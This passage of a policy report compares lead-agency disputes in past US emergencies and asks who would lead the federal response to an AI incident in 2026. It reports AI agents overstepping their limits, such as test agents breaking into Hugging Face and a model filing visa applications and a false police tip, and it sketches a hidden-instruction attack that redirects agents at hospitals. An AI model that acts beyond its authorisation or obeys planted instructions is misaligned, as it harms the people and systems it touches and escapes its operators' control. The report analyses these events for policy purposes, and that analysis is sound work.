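The strong ratings all concern things somebody could count or time, such as missing film, a day at the Superdome or $360 million spent on sand. Nobody has traced a specific number of deaths to a lead-agency dispute in any of these cases.

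The White House quickly settled which agency would lead in the blackout and the Colonial shutdown, and the disputes did little harm in either. Both decisions were easy because no agency was fighting for the job, so these cases don't show that settling the lead quickly prevents harm.

### Six recurring patterns

In the Flight 800 and anthrax cases, the choice of leader depended on a cause that nobody yet knew. Agencies can avoid this problem. The White House chose DOE to lead the Colonial Pipeline response based on the harm, and the blackout task force investigated several possible causes at once. Even when the cause is known, agencies may disagree about who should lead, as they did after the flooding of New Orleans.

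When there is a suspect, the need to protect evidence conflicts with the need to warn people. Investigators were slow to release useful information about Flight 800, the anthrax powder, SolarWinds and probably the Colonial attack. The delay may have done harm at Brentwood but probably did little after the Colonial attack. Katrina and COVID-19 had no suspect, and agencies disagreed about other things.

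Katrina and COVID-19 are the main examples of two leaders with overlapping mandates, and officials had plenty of warning about the overlap in the second. Government Executive's *Medical Catastrophe* (2005) reported that laws, presidential orders and plans named both DHS and HHS as the lead for medical care after a mass-casualty event. Fifteen years later, HHS and FEMA, which is part of DHS, passed responsibility for the COVID-19 response back and forth. However, Mississippi had the same two federal posts as Louisiana in 2005 and managed much better. Six agencies also had a claim on the Colonial Pipeline response and worked together without an open dispute.

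The cases provide less support for the idea that trouble follows when different agencies regulate and respond. The only clear example is Colonial Pipeline, where TSA was the regulator and DOE was the responder, and the worst consequence of that split was weak oversight before the attack. CISA filled both roles when it ordered repairs to federal Exchange servers, and agencies complied with its main requirement.

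On September 11, the FAA learned of the hijackings before the military, which had the fighters. Colonial Pipeline also called the wrong agency first, the FBI instead of CISA, but the FBI told CISA within hours. Katrina shows the risk of relying too much on better notification. The Coast Guard told the right office about a levee breach, but that office still reported that the levees had held.

Decisions reserved for senior officials came late on September 11 and in the Texas floods, and Chertoff never activated the catastrophe annex during Katrina. Lower-ranking officials acted faster when they already had the authority. The FAA grounded the country's aircraft, and Palm Beach County gave postal workers antibiotics before tests had confirmed contamination in their buildings. Both decisions were much easier to reverse than shooting down a plane, so they do not show that every decision should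 be delegated.

### How the remedies did when tested again

Congress passed the handover rule for air accidents in November 2000, and the first tests came about a year later. The FBI led the investigation of the September 11 crashes, with technical help from the NTSB. On November 12, 2001, American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York, killing 265 people. Many people feared another attack, but the NTSB led from the first day and eventually blamed the pilot's use of the rudder, among other factors. The division of roles worked well in both cases, though neither was as ambiguous as Flight 800.

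Liaison officers have a more mixed record. In Mississippi, the federal coordinating officer sent a FEMA employee to each of three local emergency centers before Katrina arrived, according to *Failures in National Response Plan*, and this probably helped. But the military liaison staff in the FAA's command center on September 11 did not get fighters sent after United 93. The CDC's permanent liaison to the FBI also had limited reach. In March 2005, a test falsely indicated anthrax at a Defense Department post office, and hundreds of employees went on antibiotics before anybody had checked the result with DHS, the CDC or local officials.

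Giving one person two posts worked better when officials had prepared for it. Allen's double appointment in 2005 ended the confusion over titles but disrupted a working arrangement in Mississippi. During Hurricane Sandy, trained dual-status commanders took over without a political fight, and the remaining problems involved forces outside their command.

The government divided responsibility among agencies by function when it responded to the SolarWinds, Exchange and telecommunications intrusions. This arrangement helped agencies share what they knew, but the government has not yet tested it in a crisis where minutes or hours matter.

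A sector lead did well in the Colonial shutdown, where other agencies could relax rules on trucks, ships and fuel. The February 2024 ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, a company that processes a large share of American medical claims, was a harder test. Hospitals needed cash because insurers' payments had stopped. HHS, the sector risk management agency, announced its first main relief measures 13 days after the company disclosed the attack, and the American Hospital Association called them inadequate. HHS knew the sector well, but that did not give it a quick way to replace the missing money.

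Presidents tried czars again during COVID-19, with better results for Zients, who had no rivals for the lead, than for Birx, who had several.

The handover rule and dual-status command have the best records. Both settle a narrow question in advance and leave few people unsure who decides. Czars and division by function cover many more kinds of emergency, but agencies still have to find someone to resolve their disagreements.

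### Whether unclear leadership caused the failures

Many people who studied Katrina thought unclear leadership was a central problem. The Rockefeller Institute spent three years studying how 37 Gulf Coast governments responded and titled its final report *Who's in Charge*. William Winter, the former Mississippi governor who chaired the study's committee, warned that the country would see the same lack of coordination again unless it acted. The House report *A Failure of Initiative* said that problems with command and control at every level delayed relief, but it also said the storm had often paralyzed local command by destroying the systems it relied on.

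That second finding supports a different explanation, that the government lacked the capacity to respond under any leader. Scott Wells, FEMA's deputy coordinating officer in Louisiana, told Senate investigators there was "nothing for the federal government to stick on to". The joint field office took 12 days to open, though such offices normally open within three.

Others blame lack of practice. Howitt and Leonard, Harvard scholars of crisis management, accept that the focus on terrorism and FEMA's place inside DHS did some harm, but they think the larger failure was that the country had not recognized what a major disaster requires, including the ability to improvise when it doesn't resemble earlier ones. They told the Senate that the National Response Plan was "only a plan" and not a system people had practiced. The DHS office that promoted training in it had fewer than 10 staff and relied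 largely on online courses, some as short as 15 minutes. *The Department of Defense as Lead Federal Agency* also notes congressional criticism of leaders who were hesitant or did not know the plan. Many people then wanted the military to take over because it had the resources and discipline, but the article raises the question of whether that would be compatible with American federalism.

Practice also builds trust. *Collaboration amid crisis*, a teaching note on the Katrina response, points out that organizations usually learn to cooperate by working together over time, while people in a crisis may have just met. It concludes that assigning federal roles in advance makes them clearer but does not fully solve this problem. Moynihan's *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina* describes how incident command can combine a hierarchy with a network of separate organizations. Mississippi had an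 advantage because some of the federal coordinator's staff had taught incident command and one had written a handbook on it.

People who blame leadership can fairly reply that leaders decide whether to pay for practice. Bill Carwile, the federal coordinator in Mississippi, said the money for planning, exercises and equipment disappeared starting in 2004, and he blamed DHS for rejecting the requests. FEMA's place under DHS may therefore have reduced its capacity long before the dispute over who led in New Orleans.

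We can roughly separate the explanations by imagining each case with one undisputed leader. Investigators would probably have kept track of the film at Calverton, the Superdome evacuation might have started a day earlier, and fewer state requests for medical supplies would have gone missing in 2020. But a single leader could not have filled the gaps in the SolarWinds logs, and would probably still have assumed that sealed letters were safe at Brentwood. Unclear leadership did harm in several cases, but it doesn't seem to have been the main cause of the worst harm in any of them.

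### The argument for overlapping agencies

Some scholars think overlap between agencies can be useful. Martin Landau, a political scientist, opened a 1969 article on duplication in government with the example of an airliner that landed safely despite a damaged rudder because the pilot could compensate with other parts of the aircraft. Landau thought duplication could also be useful in public administration, where reformers usually treated it as waste.

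If one agency misses a warning one time in ten, two agencies that fail independently will both miss it one time in a hundred, and three will all miss it one time in a thousand. Landau made this point in a passage that appears in Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022), writing that reliability increases geometrically as parts are added arithmetically. He also argued that an organization with the "absolutely minimal number of parts" could not detect its own errors, according to Acquisition Talk's *DoD's attempt at rational calculus may be the height of folly* (2021).

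Government Executive's *When Interagency Conflict Is a Good Thing* (2018) describes an argument by the legal scholars Farber and O'Connell that some conflict between agencies protects against groupthink and can make decisions look more legitimate. The Flight 800 inquiry gives this some support, since FBI managers might have taken longer to accept that there was no crime if nobody outside the FBI had been examining the wreckage.

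However, Landau's calculation depends on agencies failing independently, and they often share information and assumptions. Doran's *Legislative Organization and Administrative Redundancy* traces much of the overlap in federal programs to congressional committees that want to protect their own jurisdictions. Congress mostly creates overlap by accident, so there is no reason to expect anyone has checked whether the agencies would fail independently.

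Scott Sagan, in *Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that adding guards at nuclear sites can make them less secure. He identified three mechanisms, and two of them fit these cases:

- In a common-mode error, one mistake defeats every layer. The Army, the CDC and the Postal Service all believed that a sealed letter was safe.
- In social shirking, each party leaves the work to another. The police and the National Guard each thought the other led at the Superdome.
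- In overcompensation, people take more risks because they feel protected. None of these cases provides a clear example.

Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulated a simple security system and found support for two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Bunn's *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* argued that Sagan had shown only that planners need to think carefully about numbers, and that more guards might still bring a substantial benefit. Michael Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) modeled agencies that choose how hard to work and whose goals may differ from those of their political superiors. An official who adds a second agency therefore cannot assume that the first will keep working as before.

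Under Landau's math, adding agencies to a chain makes failure more likely. If five offices must each pass on a request, and each succeeds nine times out of ten, the request gets through only about 59 percent of the time. The hijacking protocol was such a chain. The FAA and NORAD had different jobs, so neither was a backup for the other. Boston Center's direct call to the air defense sector added useful redundancy by giving the request a second route.

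Merging agencies does not remove the problem. *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space* (Freeman and Rossi 2012) argues for coordinating agencies in a way that keeps the competition and accountability that overlap can provide. Its reason, as summarized in Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews, is that a merger would probably reproduce the same coordination problems inside "ever-larger bureaucracies". FEMA's years inside DHS fit that prediction well. ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies work, says that specialist agencies bring expertise but can waste it by working at cross-purposes.

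Overlap between agencies seems most valuable for noticing and diagnosing a problem, where a second opinion can correct the first. It does the most damage when two agencies must decide what to do with the same physical thing, such as a piece of wreckage or a fleet of buses. A president could encourage several agencies to look for the cause of an emergency and still name one person to allocate the buses.

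### Limits of the sample

Investigators write far more about failures than about successes. William Tobin worked beside the NTSB for about 25 years with little trouble, but Congress held a hearing on the one case that went badly. If in most large emergencies agencies disagree about which of them should lead, and they usually manage anyway, then finding a dispute in nearly every failure is weak evidence that disputes cause failures. Nobody has counted the disputes in emergencies that went well, so we don't know how common they are.

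Hindsight can also make rules look clearer or vaguer than they did at the time. The Senate and House inquiries had months to study the plan and still disagreed about whether Chertoff had to declare anything, even though his redundant declaration seems an obvious mistake to anyone who has read the plan's definition of an Incident of National Significance. Rules can look vaguer because officials who made a bad decision have a reason to say the text was unclear.

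The cases are not independent. Bush wrote HSPD-5 partly in response to September 11, and Katrina then exposed problems in the response plan that the directive required. The same few agencies appear repeatedly, so a pattern specific to the FBI can be mistaken for one that holds across emergencies. Eleven cases are also too few to separate the effect of a rule from the effects of the people involved and the type of emergency.

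All the cases are American, though Canada shared the blackout inquiry. The United States has powerful governors, thousands of local police forces and an independent accident investigator, and many of these disputes arose from this arrangement. A country with one national police force would have fewer agencies competing to lead, but it might also have fewer people able to notice that the lead agency was wrong.

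## Who would lead in an AI emergency under the arrangements of 2026

As of early December 2026, no public law, directive or plan appears to name a lead agency for an emergency caused by an AI system, so officials would have to use older rules. If the system broke into computers, the FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would divide the work under PPD-41. If it also cut off electricity or closed hospitals, the departments responsible for those sectors would have a claim to lead, and FEMA could coordinate relief if the president declared an emergency.

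Since the summer, President Trump has created a task force on AI, and three agencies have published guidance for AI developers. The task force and guidance affect who would hear about an AI incident, but they don't establish who would be in charge.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4, 2026. "Super intelligence", or SI, is his preferred term for AI, and a recent executive order directed agencies to use it in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Force. His vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC); Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. The Force answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie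 Wiles, according to the Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). None of the four heads an agency that normally manages domestic emergencies.

The Force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day deadline (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), so it has until February 12, 2027. POLITICO obtained the charter, and N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*, a Croatian account of POLITICO's story, describes it. The Force is to work out how the government and companies could prepare for and respond to threats from AI, and to write a report on the risks. Wiles can extend the Force's life or give its functions to another agency. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the members are also to consider whether the law should require AI developers to report breaches and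 hacks to the government.

None of the reported terms gives the Force operational command. The White House has released few details, so the full charter could contain a power journalists have not reported. But a charter cannot transfer powers that Congress gave to cabinet secretaries. If an AI agent were disrupting bank payments, the Treasury Secretary and the FBI director would not have to follow Clayton's advice unless Trump ordered them to.

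So far the Force has mostly worked on reporting and on the companies' own safeguards. At its first meeting, members commissioned the president's science advisers to study AI risks. They also agreed to develop a system for developers to warn the government of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. (A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to ignore its safety rules.) Michael is in charge of building the system, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The members did not discuss new laws or rules.

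At the task force's November 12 meeting, Michael described progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents, and members discussed how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to the administration's account in CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reports that the administration had still not announced any mandatory reporting.

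On December 3, officials met with six companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety in September. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year and to aim for reviews by independent board committees by January 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. These steps might prevent an emergency, but they would not help officials decide who should manage one.

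Clayton has more competing duties than the earlier crisis czars Ron Klain and Jeffrey Zients did. He runs the intelligence community and has been acting National Cyber Director since November. In October, Stan reported that Clayton and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, would lead the Force's working group on the accord. Cairncross's departure may have left Clayton with both roles. In a crisis lasting several days, he would have to oversee foreign intelligence and cyber policy while mediating between agencies.

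### The other claimants

Several agencies could contribute something the others lack.

| Agency | What it could do in an AI incident | What limits its claim to lead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CISA | Help victims protect and restore their systems | Has lost many staff; cannot make private victims accept help |
| FBI | Find whoever was responsible and preserve evidence | May have no suspect if an AI agent acted on its own |
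| National Security Agency (NSA) | Assess advanced models and foreign involvement | Has no lead role under PPD-41 |
| Commerce Department's AI center | Explain how a model behaves and test it | Small budget and no permanent head |
| FTC | Investigate companies that mislead or mistreat consumers | Does not run emergency responses |
| Sector risk management agencies | Deal with the affected banks, utilities or hospitals | Each covers only its own sector |
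| FEMA | Coordinate relief and pay other agencies for help | Usually needs a Stafford Act declaration |

An executive order strengthened the NSA's position in June 2026. It asks developers to give the government access to their most advanced models for 30 days before release, and the NSA decides which models it covers, according to Breaking Defense (2026). Companies take part voluntarily, but if they do, NSA staff could know more about a new model than anyone else in the government. That would be a good reason to consult them, but a weaker reason to let a military intelligence agency run an emergency in American hospitals.

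The Commerce Department's center, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), also has relevant expertise. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that the head of NIST was filling in as the center's director in November. The government had hired and fired one director within days in April, and his replacement had resigned after a few months. The center receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, and has stopped publishing its research.

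Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's officials to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften the center's findings to suit the industry, while others think the connection could bring the center more attention and money. Reporting to the White House could also get a technical assessment to the president faster in an emergency. But because the arrangement is informal, an FBI agent or a CISA engineer who needed the center's help would not know whether to ask Commerce or the White House.

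The Justice Department has its own Super Intelligence Task Force, which Attorney General Todd Blanche created in an October 13 memorandum. It coordinates the department's AI cases and is the department's main contact with Clayton's group, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*. The FBI is a member of the task force.

If the task force asks, prosecutors should notify it before they file charges in an AI case. They can skip this step if there is an imminent threat to public safety or they might lose evidence, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. That exception should keep the new task force from slowing urgent investigations. Blanche's memorandum is mainly about people who misuse AI, such as foreign agents and fraudsters, so it offers less guidance on an AI system that does harm without anyone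 telling it to.

The FTC would probably become important later, when investigators asked whether a developer had misled its customers. The FTC and the FBI might still want the same company records for different cases. The Force's planned committee on law enforcement and consumer protection could deal with that overlap.

The sector agencies would be involved from the start if an incident reached their industries. The Treasury, for example, has an office that shares cyber threat information with the financial sector and coordinates its incident responses, according to Horizon Launchpad's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. The Department of Homeland Security is responsible for the information technology sector. A new House bill, described in ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*, would write that role into law and have CISA carry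 it out. Under the bill, if an AI developer's agent broke into another technology company, CISA would be the government's main partner for both companies.

### What the October guidance counts as an incident

On October 16, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). It contains ten voluntary practices, mainly for organizations that train or test AI agents. An AI agent is a system that can use software tools and take a series of actions toward a goal, often with little supervision.

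The agencies introduced the term "SI control incident" for cases in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise its operator's policies, controls or security measures. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. The agencies therefore treat an action as instructed if the agent was obeying a command that a hacker hid in a document, or if the action resulted from a backdoor that somebody deliberately built into the model. Such actions cannot be the primary cause of a control incident.

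An ordinary cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its data, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source of the trouble. One event can be both, such as when an agent acting without instructions breaks into another company's network. A control incident can also have little to do with computer security. The agencies' examples include an agent that operates physical equipment or makes payments without authorization.

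If an AI agent ignored its limits without outside interference, its developer has to find out why. If a hacker was directing the agent, the developer also has to deal with an intruder. This distinction is useful to the developer, but the government may have to respond before anybody knows which of these happened.

### Why the lead would depend on the cause

Suppose that an AI agent handling orders for a drug wholesaler cancels deliveries to several hundred hospitals. By evening, some of the hospitals are running out of medicine. Investigators might eventually reach any of these conclusions:

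| What investigators find | Type of event | Agencies with the most direct role |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent acted without instructions | SI control incident | CISA to help the companies, with CAISSI and the NSA advising on the model |
| An outsider sent the agent a hidden command | Cyberattack | FBI to pursue the attacker, CISA to help the companies |
| An employee told the agent to cancel the orders | Crime or human error | FBI if there was a crime; possibly no cyber agency if it was a mistake |

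The hospitals need the same medicine in all three cases, and HHS knows the hospitals best. But the cause affects which agencies have legal powers they can use and whose priorities are likely to win. If a person is behind the attack, the FBI has good reason to keep details secret while it looks for them, but if the agent acted on its own, other companies using the same model need to know as soon as possible.

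NIST, NSA and CISA wrote their definition for companies and did not use it to assign lead agencies. Under PPD-41, the FBI and CISA can also start work at the same time, so neither would have to wait for a final answer. The problem is therefore less serious than at Calverton, where the FBI and the NTSB needed the same pieces of wreckage, but the agencies would still need to decide how much to disclose and who should speak for the government.

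After an aircraft accident, the Attorney General decides whether the signs of a crime are strong enough for the FBI to take priority. No official appears to have a similar duty after an AI incident. The developer would hold much of the evidence, including the records of what the AI agent did. It would also have an interest in the incident being treated as a crime, because a company that can blame a hacker looks more like a victim than one whose own product went wrong.

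Some cases would also have mixed causes. For instance, a hacker might direct an agent to copy one file, and the agent might then enter a dozen other systems the hacker had not mentioned. The agencies use the phrase "primary cause", which leaves room for judgment in such a case, but do not say who would decide if the developer and the FBI disagreed.

House Republicans have proposed a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to determine the causes of major incidents. Its members would have to vote before opening an investigation and would have no enforcement powers. The board could produce a more independent account than a developer's own report, but probably not during the emergency.

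### Whom a developer should tell

Under the October guidance, as summarized by National Law Review, a developer should notify everyone whose systems its agent compromised, even if they were not the agent's final target. The developer should also make any legally required reports to CISA and law enforcement. After that, it can voluntarily tell CAISSI and the NSA's AI security center about the agent's behavior, including near-misses. These voluntary reports should explain which systems the agent entered, what it did without permission, and why.

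This order sensibly puts existing legal duties first, but a developer could end up reporting to four agencies. Michael's system might combine those reports or add a fifth recipient. None of the four agencies is responsible for deciding whether the reports together amount to a national emergency.

The pending CISA rule on incident reporting will cover only part of the problem, because it applies to companies that experience a cyber incident themselves. A hospital covered by the rule would probably have to report losing its network to an AI agent. It is less clear that the agent's developer would have to, since the developer might not have suffered an incident. An unauthorized payment or phone call by an agent might not count as a cyber incident.

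Voluntary reporting also depends on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which gives companies legal protection when they monitor their networks for threats and share what they find with each other or the government. A temporary extension keeps the law in force only until December 11, 2026. Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections through 2035 as part of the annual defense bill, according to DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*.

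Renewal of the cyber information-sharing law is stalled in the Senate, where Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, says any long-term renewal must include a provision on speech, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Congress had apparently not renewed the law by December 4.

If the 2015 law lapses, the FBI and CISA could still work on an incident, and companies could still call them. But lawyers would have more reason to advise caution, because some defensive monitoring might break wiretapping rules without the law's protection. Infrastructure companies would have less legal protection than they did in November, when the Force was looking for ways to let them report attacks without fear of legal consequences.

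### The Hugging Face intrusion as a test

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The attack lasted from July 11 to July 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. According to its August technical report, OpenAI found on July 20 that its agents had probably been responsible. IBTimes UK reports that nearly 700 agents took part.

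Hugging Face therefore announced the attack four days before OpenAI connected it to its own agents. During those four days, anyone in the government trying to classify the incident would have lacked the most important fact, that OpenAI's agents were the source, which was in OpenAI's records. The October definition did not exist yet, but it fits the attack well if nobody told the agents to leave the test and enter Hugging Face's systems. If so, what had looked like an ordinary intrusion could be recognized as a control incident once OpenAI identified the source.

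It is unclear when either company first contacted the FBI or CISA, or how much the agencies helped Hugging Face. There is no public sign that the agencies formed a Cyber Unified Coordination Group (UCG). Once OpenAI had accepted responsibility, the FBI no longer needed to ask who the attacker was, which is usually its first question. The more useful questions were why the AI agents had acted this way and whether they had entered other systems. PPD-41 does not assign those questions to CAISI, although CAISI's staff test AI models.

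Officials could reasonably have decided not to form a UCG if they considered the attack on its own. Hugging Face is important to AI developers, but the attack did not cause anything like the fuel shortages that followed the Colonial Pipeline shutdown. The case for a UCG became stronger as other incidents came to light, because officials can judge related incidents together.

Four developers had disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorized actions by agents between July and October, and about half affected someone outside the company. An executive of the security company Mitiga gave this count in a TechRadar article, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* He thinks the true number is over 80, though that is his own tally and his company sells security services. The cases involved different companies and models, so officials could also reasonably have decided they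 were unrelated.

The delays varied a lot:

| Incident | Developer | Delay |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intrusion into Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | 7 days from the end of the attack until OpenAI identified its agents |
| False tip to Philadelphia police about a homicide, July 18 | Anthropic | 72 days before anyone detected it |
| Breach in Australia | OpenAI | 84 days before OpenAI notified Australia |
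| Breach involving Google's Gemini, May | Google | About four months before Google confirmed it |

The Hugging Face case was quicker than the others, perhaps partly because the victim had noticed the attack. Outside researchers were the first to find some of the other incidents, according to CNA.

TechRadar's list of affected systems includes State Department forms and the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. In September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported. In the Force's first case, a test model from Anthropic, another leading developer, had submitted visa applications.

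In these cases, the federal government was both a victim and a responder. The State Department would decide what to do about its own forms, and CISA could order the department to protect its systems. The government had more authority than it had at Hugging Face, but it could use that authority only if it knew about the incidents. A false visa application may look like fraud by a person, and the officer who receives it has no obvious reason to call an AI agency.

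The Force responded to the Anthropic case mainly with a warning to the industry. According to Stan, its leaders said they would not tolerate "delayed notification" and "inadequate corrective action". They did not say how soon a developer had to report or what would happen if it was late.

### Whether AI incidents need their own federal plan

The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, argues that no federal plan covers an AI emergency. The administration has chosen to extend its existing plans and practices. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to include AI in existing incident response doctrine and in the work of existing response teams. ExecutiveGov reports that NIST presented the October guidance as progress on that instruction.

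There are good reasons to extend existing doctrine. Companies already have response teams that know it, and many AI incidents will look like ordinary intrusions at first. A separate plan would require someone to decide at the outset whether AI was involved, which took OpenAI a week in July. A new plan is also of little use if the people who need it have not practiced it, as Hurricane Katrina showed.

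In its summary of a May workshop on managing AI incidents, which had more than 400 participants, NIST wrote that traditional response methods "may fracture or be incomplete" when applied to AI. Participants warned that automated attacks and failures could unfold faster than people could react. NIST plans to add a part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI to its main incident response guide. It is also considering a second part on misuse, malfunctions and other unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

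But NIST's guide is mainly for organizations managing their own incidents. An improved version could help the drug wholesaler work out what its agent had done, but NIST could not use it to decide whether HHS, CISA or the FBI should lead the government's response that evening, because NIST cannot give those agencies orders. The Future Society is right about that gap, though filling it might not require a separate AI plan. The president could amend PPD-41 to specify who determines the cause of an incident when no attacker is apparent, and who leads while the cause is unknown.

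## Which patterns an AI incident would reproduce

No AI incident that companies have disclosed has disrupted several American industries at once, so this case is hypothetical. A hospital network, a payments firm and a fuel pipeline company all use AI agents built on one developer's model. The agents order drugs for 40 hospitals, screen card payments for fraud and schedule fuel deliveries. At 9 a.m. one Tuesday, a few hours after the developer updated the model, the agents start canceling drug orders, freezing shops' accounts and sending fuel to the wrong terminals. The cause could be an attacker, a faulty update or the model's own behavior.

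### From hour 1 to day 3

At hour 1, each company knows only about its own problem, and no official yet knows that there is a joint decision to make. The pipeline company suspects an intruder and calls the FBI, which leads threat response under PPD-41 and brings in CISA for asset response. The hospitals tell HHS, the agency responsible for their sector. The payments firm thinks it has an ordinary software bug and tells nobody. Only the developer could notice that three customers' agents went wrong after the same update, and it could reverse the update within minutes. Even the developer might miss the connection if the customers bought the model through different cloud companies. Resellers and cloud providers may control the technical records, according to ExecutiveGov's report on NIST's May workshop on AI incidents.

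By hour 6, CISA has connected the three cases. Hospitals are postponing operations, and shops in several states cannot take cards. Many officials now have a claim to lead:

- The FBI, CISA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence each lead one function under PPD-41.
- HHS, the Treasury and the Department of Energy (DOE) are responsible for the three sectors, and TSA can give pipeline owners binding orders.
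- The Secretary of Homeland Security can coordinate under HSPD-5, because more than one federal agency is substantially involved.
- Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs the Super Intelligence Force, though neither post lets him command the other agencies.

The developer has records of what each agent did. It has found a suspicious instruction in a file at the hospitals but nothing similar at the pipeline. It can suspend the model for everyone, but hundreds of other hospitals use the model to check prescriptions, so somebody has to decide whether to ask for a suspension.

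On day 1, the developer reverses the update. The payments agents return to normal, but the hospital agents keep canceling orders. The White House has formed a Cyber Unified Coordination Group (UCG). In it, the FBI wants to keep the suspicious file secret, while CISA wants to warn every customer, though only the developer knows who the customers are. A governor has asked for a Stafford Act declaration, which would give FEMA a claim to coordinate relief. A leader still has to decide what to tell the other customers and the public.

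By day 3, investigators believe that a criminal planted the instruction and that the update had weakened the model's defenses against it, but they still cannot explain what happened at the pipeline. The FBI now has a stronger claim to the hospital case, while HHS and DOE have the most relief work. The developer says its agents are ready to restart, but only its own staff can show that this is true. The October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA recommends rebuilding from verified copies and checking that the new controls would have caught the incident, according to National Law Review. But the guidance is voluntary, and no official has to approve the restart, which HHS would like sooner than the FBI would.

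### AI crisis exercises

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises at RAND, a research organization, that posed a similar problem. Players acted as the president's senior national security officials for two hours. In the first round, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and utilities had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading worldwide.

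The players wanted a different, incompatible response for each suspect. If China was responsible, they wanted to prepare for Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help in locking down networks. They identified some "no-regret" steps that made sense whatever the cause, such as isolating data centers that might be compromised. But they thought the government was poorly equipped to shut down selected systems, and they did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first.

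The exercises are good evidence that an unknown cause can paralyze a response, but weak evidence about lead-agency disputes. A facilitator played the national security adviser and ran each meeting, so the players never had to discuss who was in charge. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts.

In tabletop exercises, European officials spent time at an earlier stage, debating whether they were in a national crisis, because they had no agreed threshold for one. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional AI model for cyberattacks, and the government had publicly backed the model's developer. The players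 also had to rely on the developer's own account of the risk.

CISA held its first AI incident exercise in June 2024, with more than 50 experts from government and industry. According to SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise*, the exercise lasted four hours and covered threats to the confidentiality, integrity or availability of AI systems and anything connected to them. That scope fits a hacked AI system better than an agent that misuses access its owner gave it.

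Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*, citing Axios, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and others have privately worked through scenarios in which a rogue AI damages banks, telecommunications or utilities. OpenAI said it does not treat such scenarios as inevitable. Joint exercises with the government would be more useful, because in the hypothetical case the developer has the facts and the government has to deal with the shortages.

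### Uncertain cause

An AI incident is likely to repeat the dispute over an unknown cause that followed Flight 800. AI systems can produce different outputs under similar conditions, so investigators may not be able to reproduce what happened. Participants in the NIST workshop also warned that ordinary network monitoring may not detect a hidden instruction.

The October definition of a control incident would not settle the matter, because it could cover both a faulty update and the model's own conduct. The two need different remedies, since the developer can reverse a faulty update but may have to withdraw a model that pursues goals nobody gave it.

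Not knowing the cause would matter most when one response rules out another, as with the RAND players' choice between confronting China and asking for its help. For relief work, the president could choose a temporary lead agency based on which harm is worst, as the White House did after the Colonial Pipeline attack. In the hypothetical case, that would probably be HHS, because patients are in more danger than shoppers. But HHS knows little about pipelines or card payments, so it would depend on DOE and the Treasury for much of the work.

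### Evidence and warnings

A conflict between protecting evidence and warning people is also likely. For example, if investigators published the text of the hidden instruction, other hospitals could search their files for it, but the attacker would learn what the investigators had found.

The developer would have its own reasons to stay silent. Lawyers writing in National Law Review advise companies to have a lawyer direct incident investigations where appropriate, so that they can keep the results confidential in court. Clayton has also said that developers must answer for what their agents do. In October, he said of AI products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible," according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. His rule gives developers good reason to be careful, but also to say little until they know whose fault an incident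 was.

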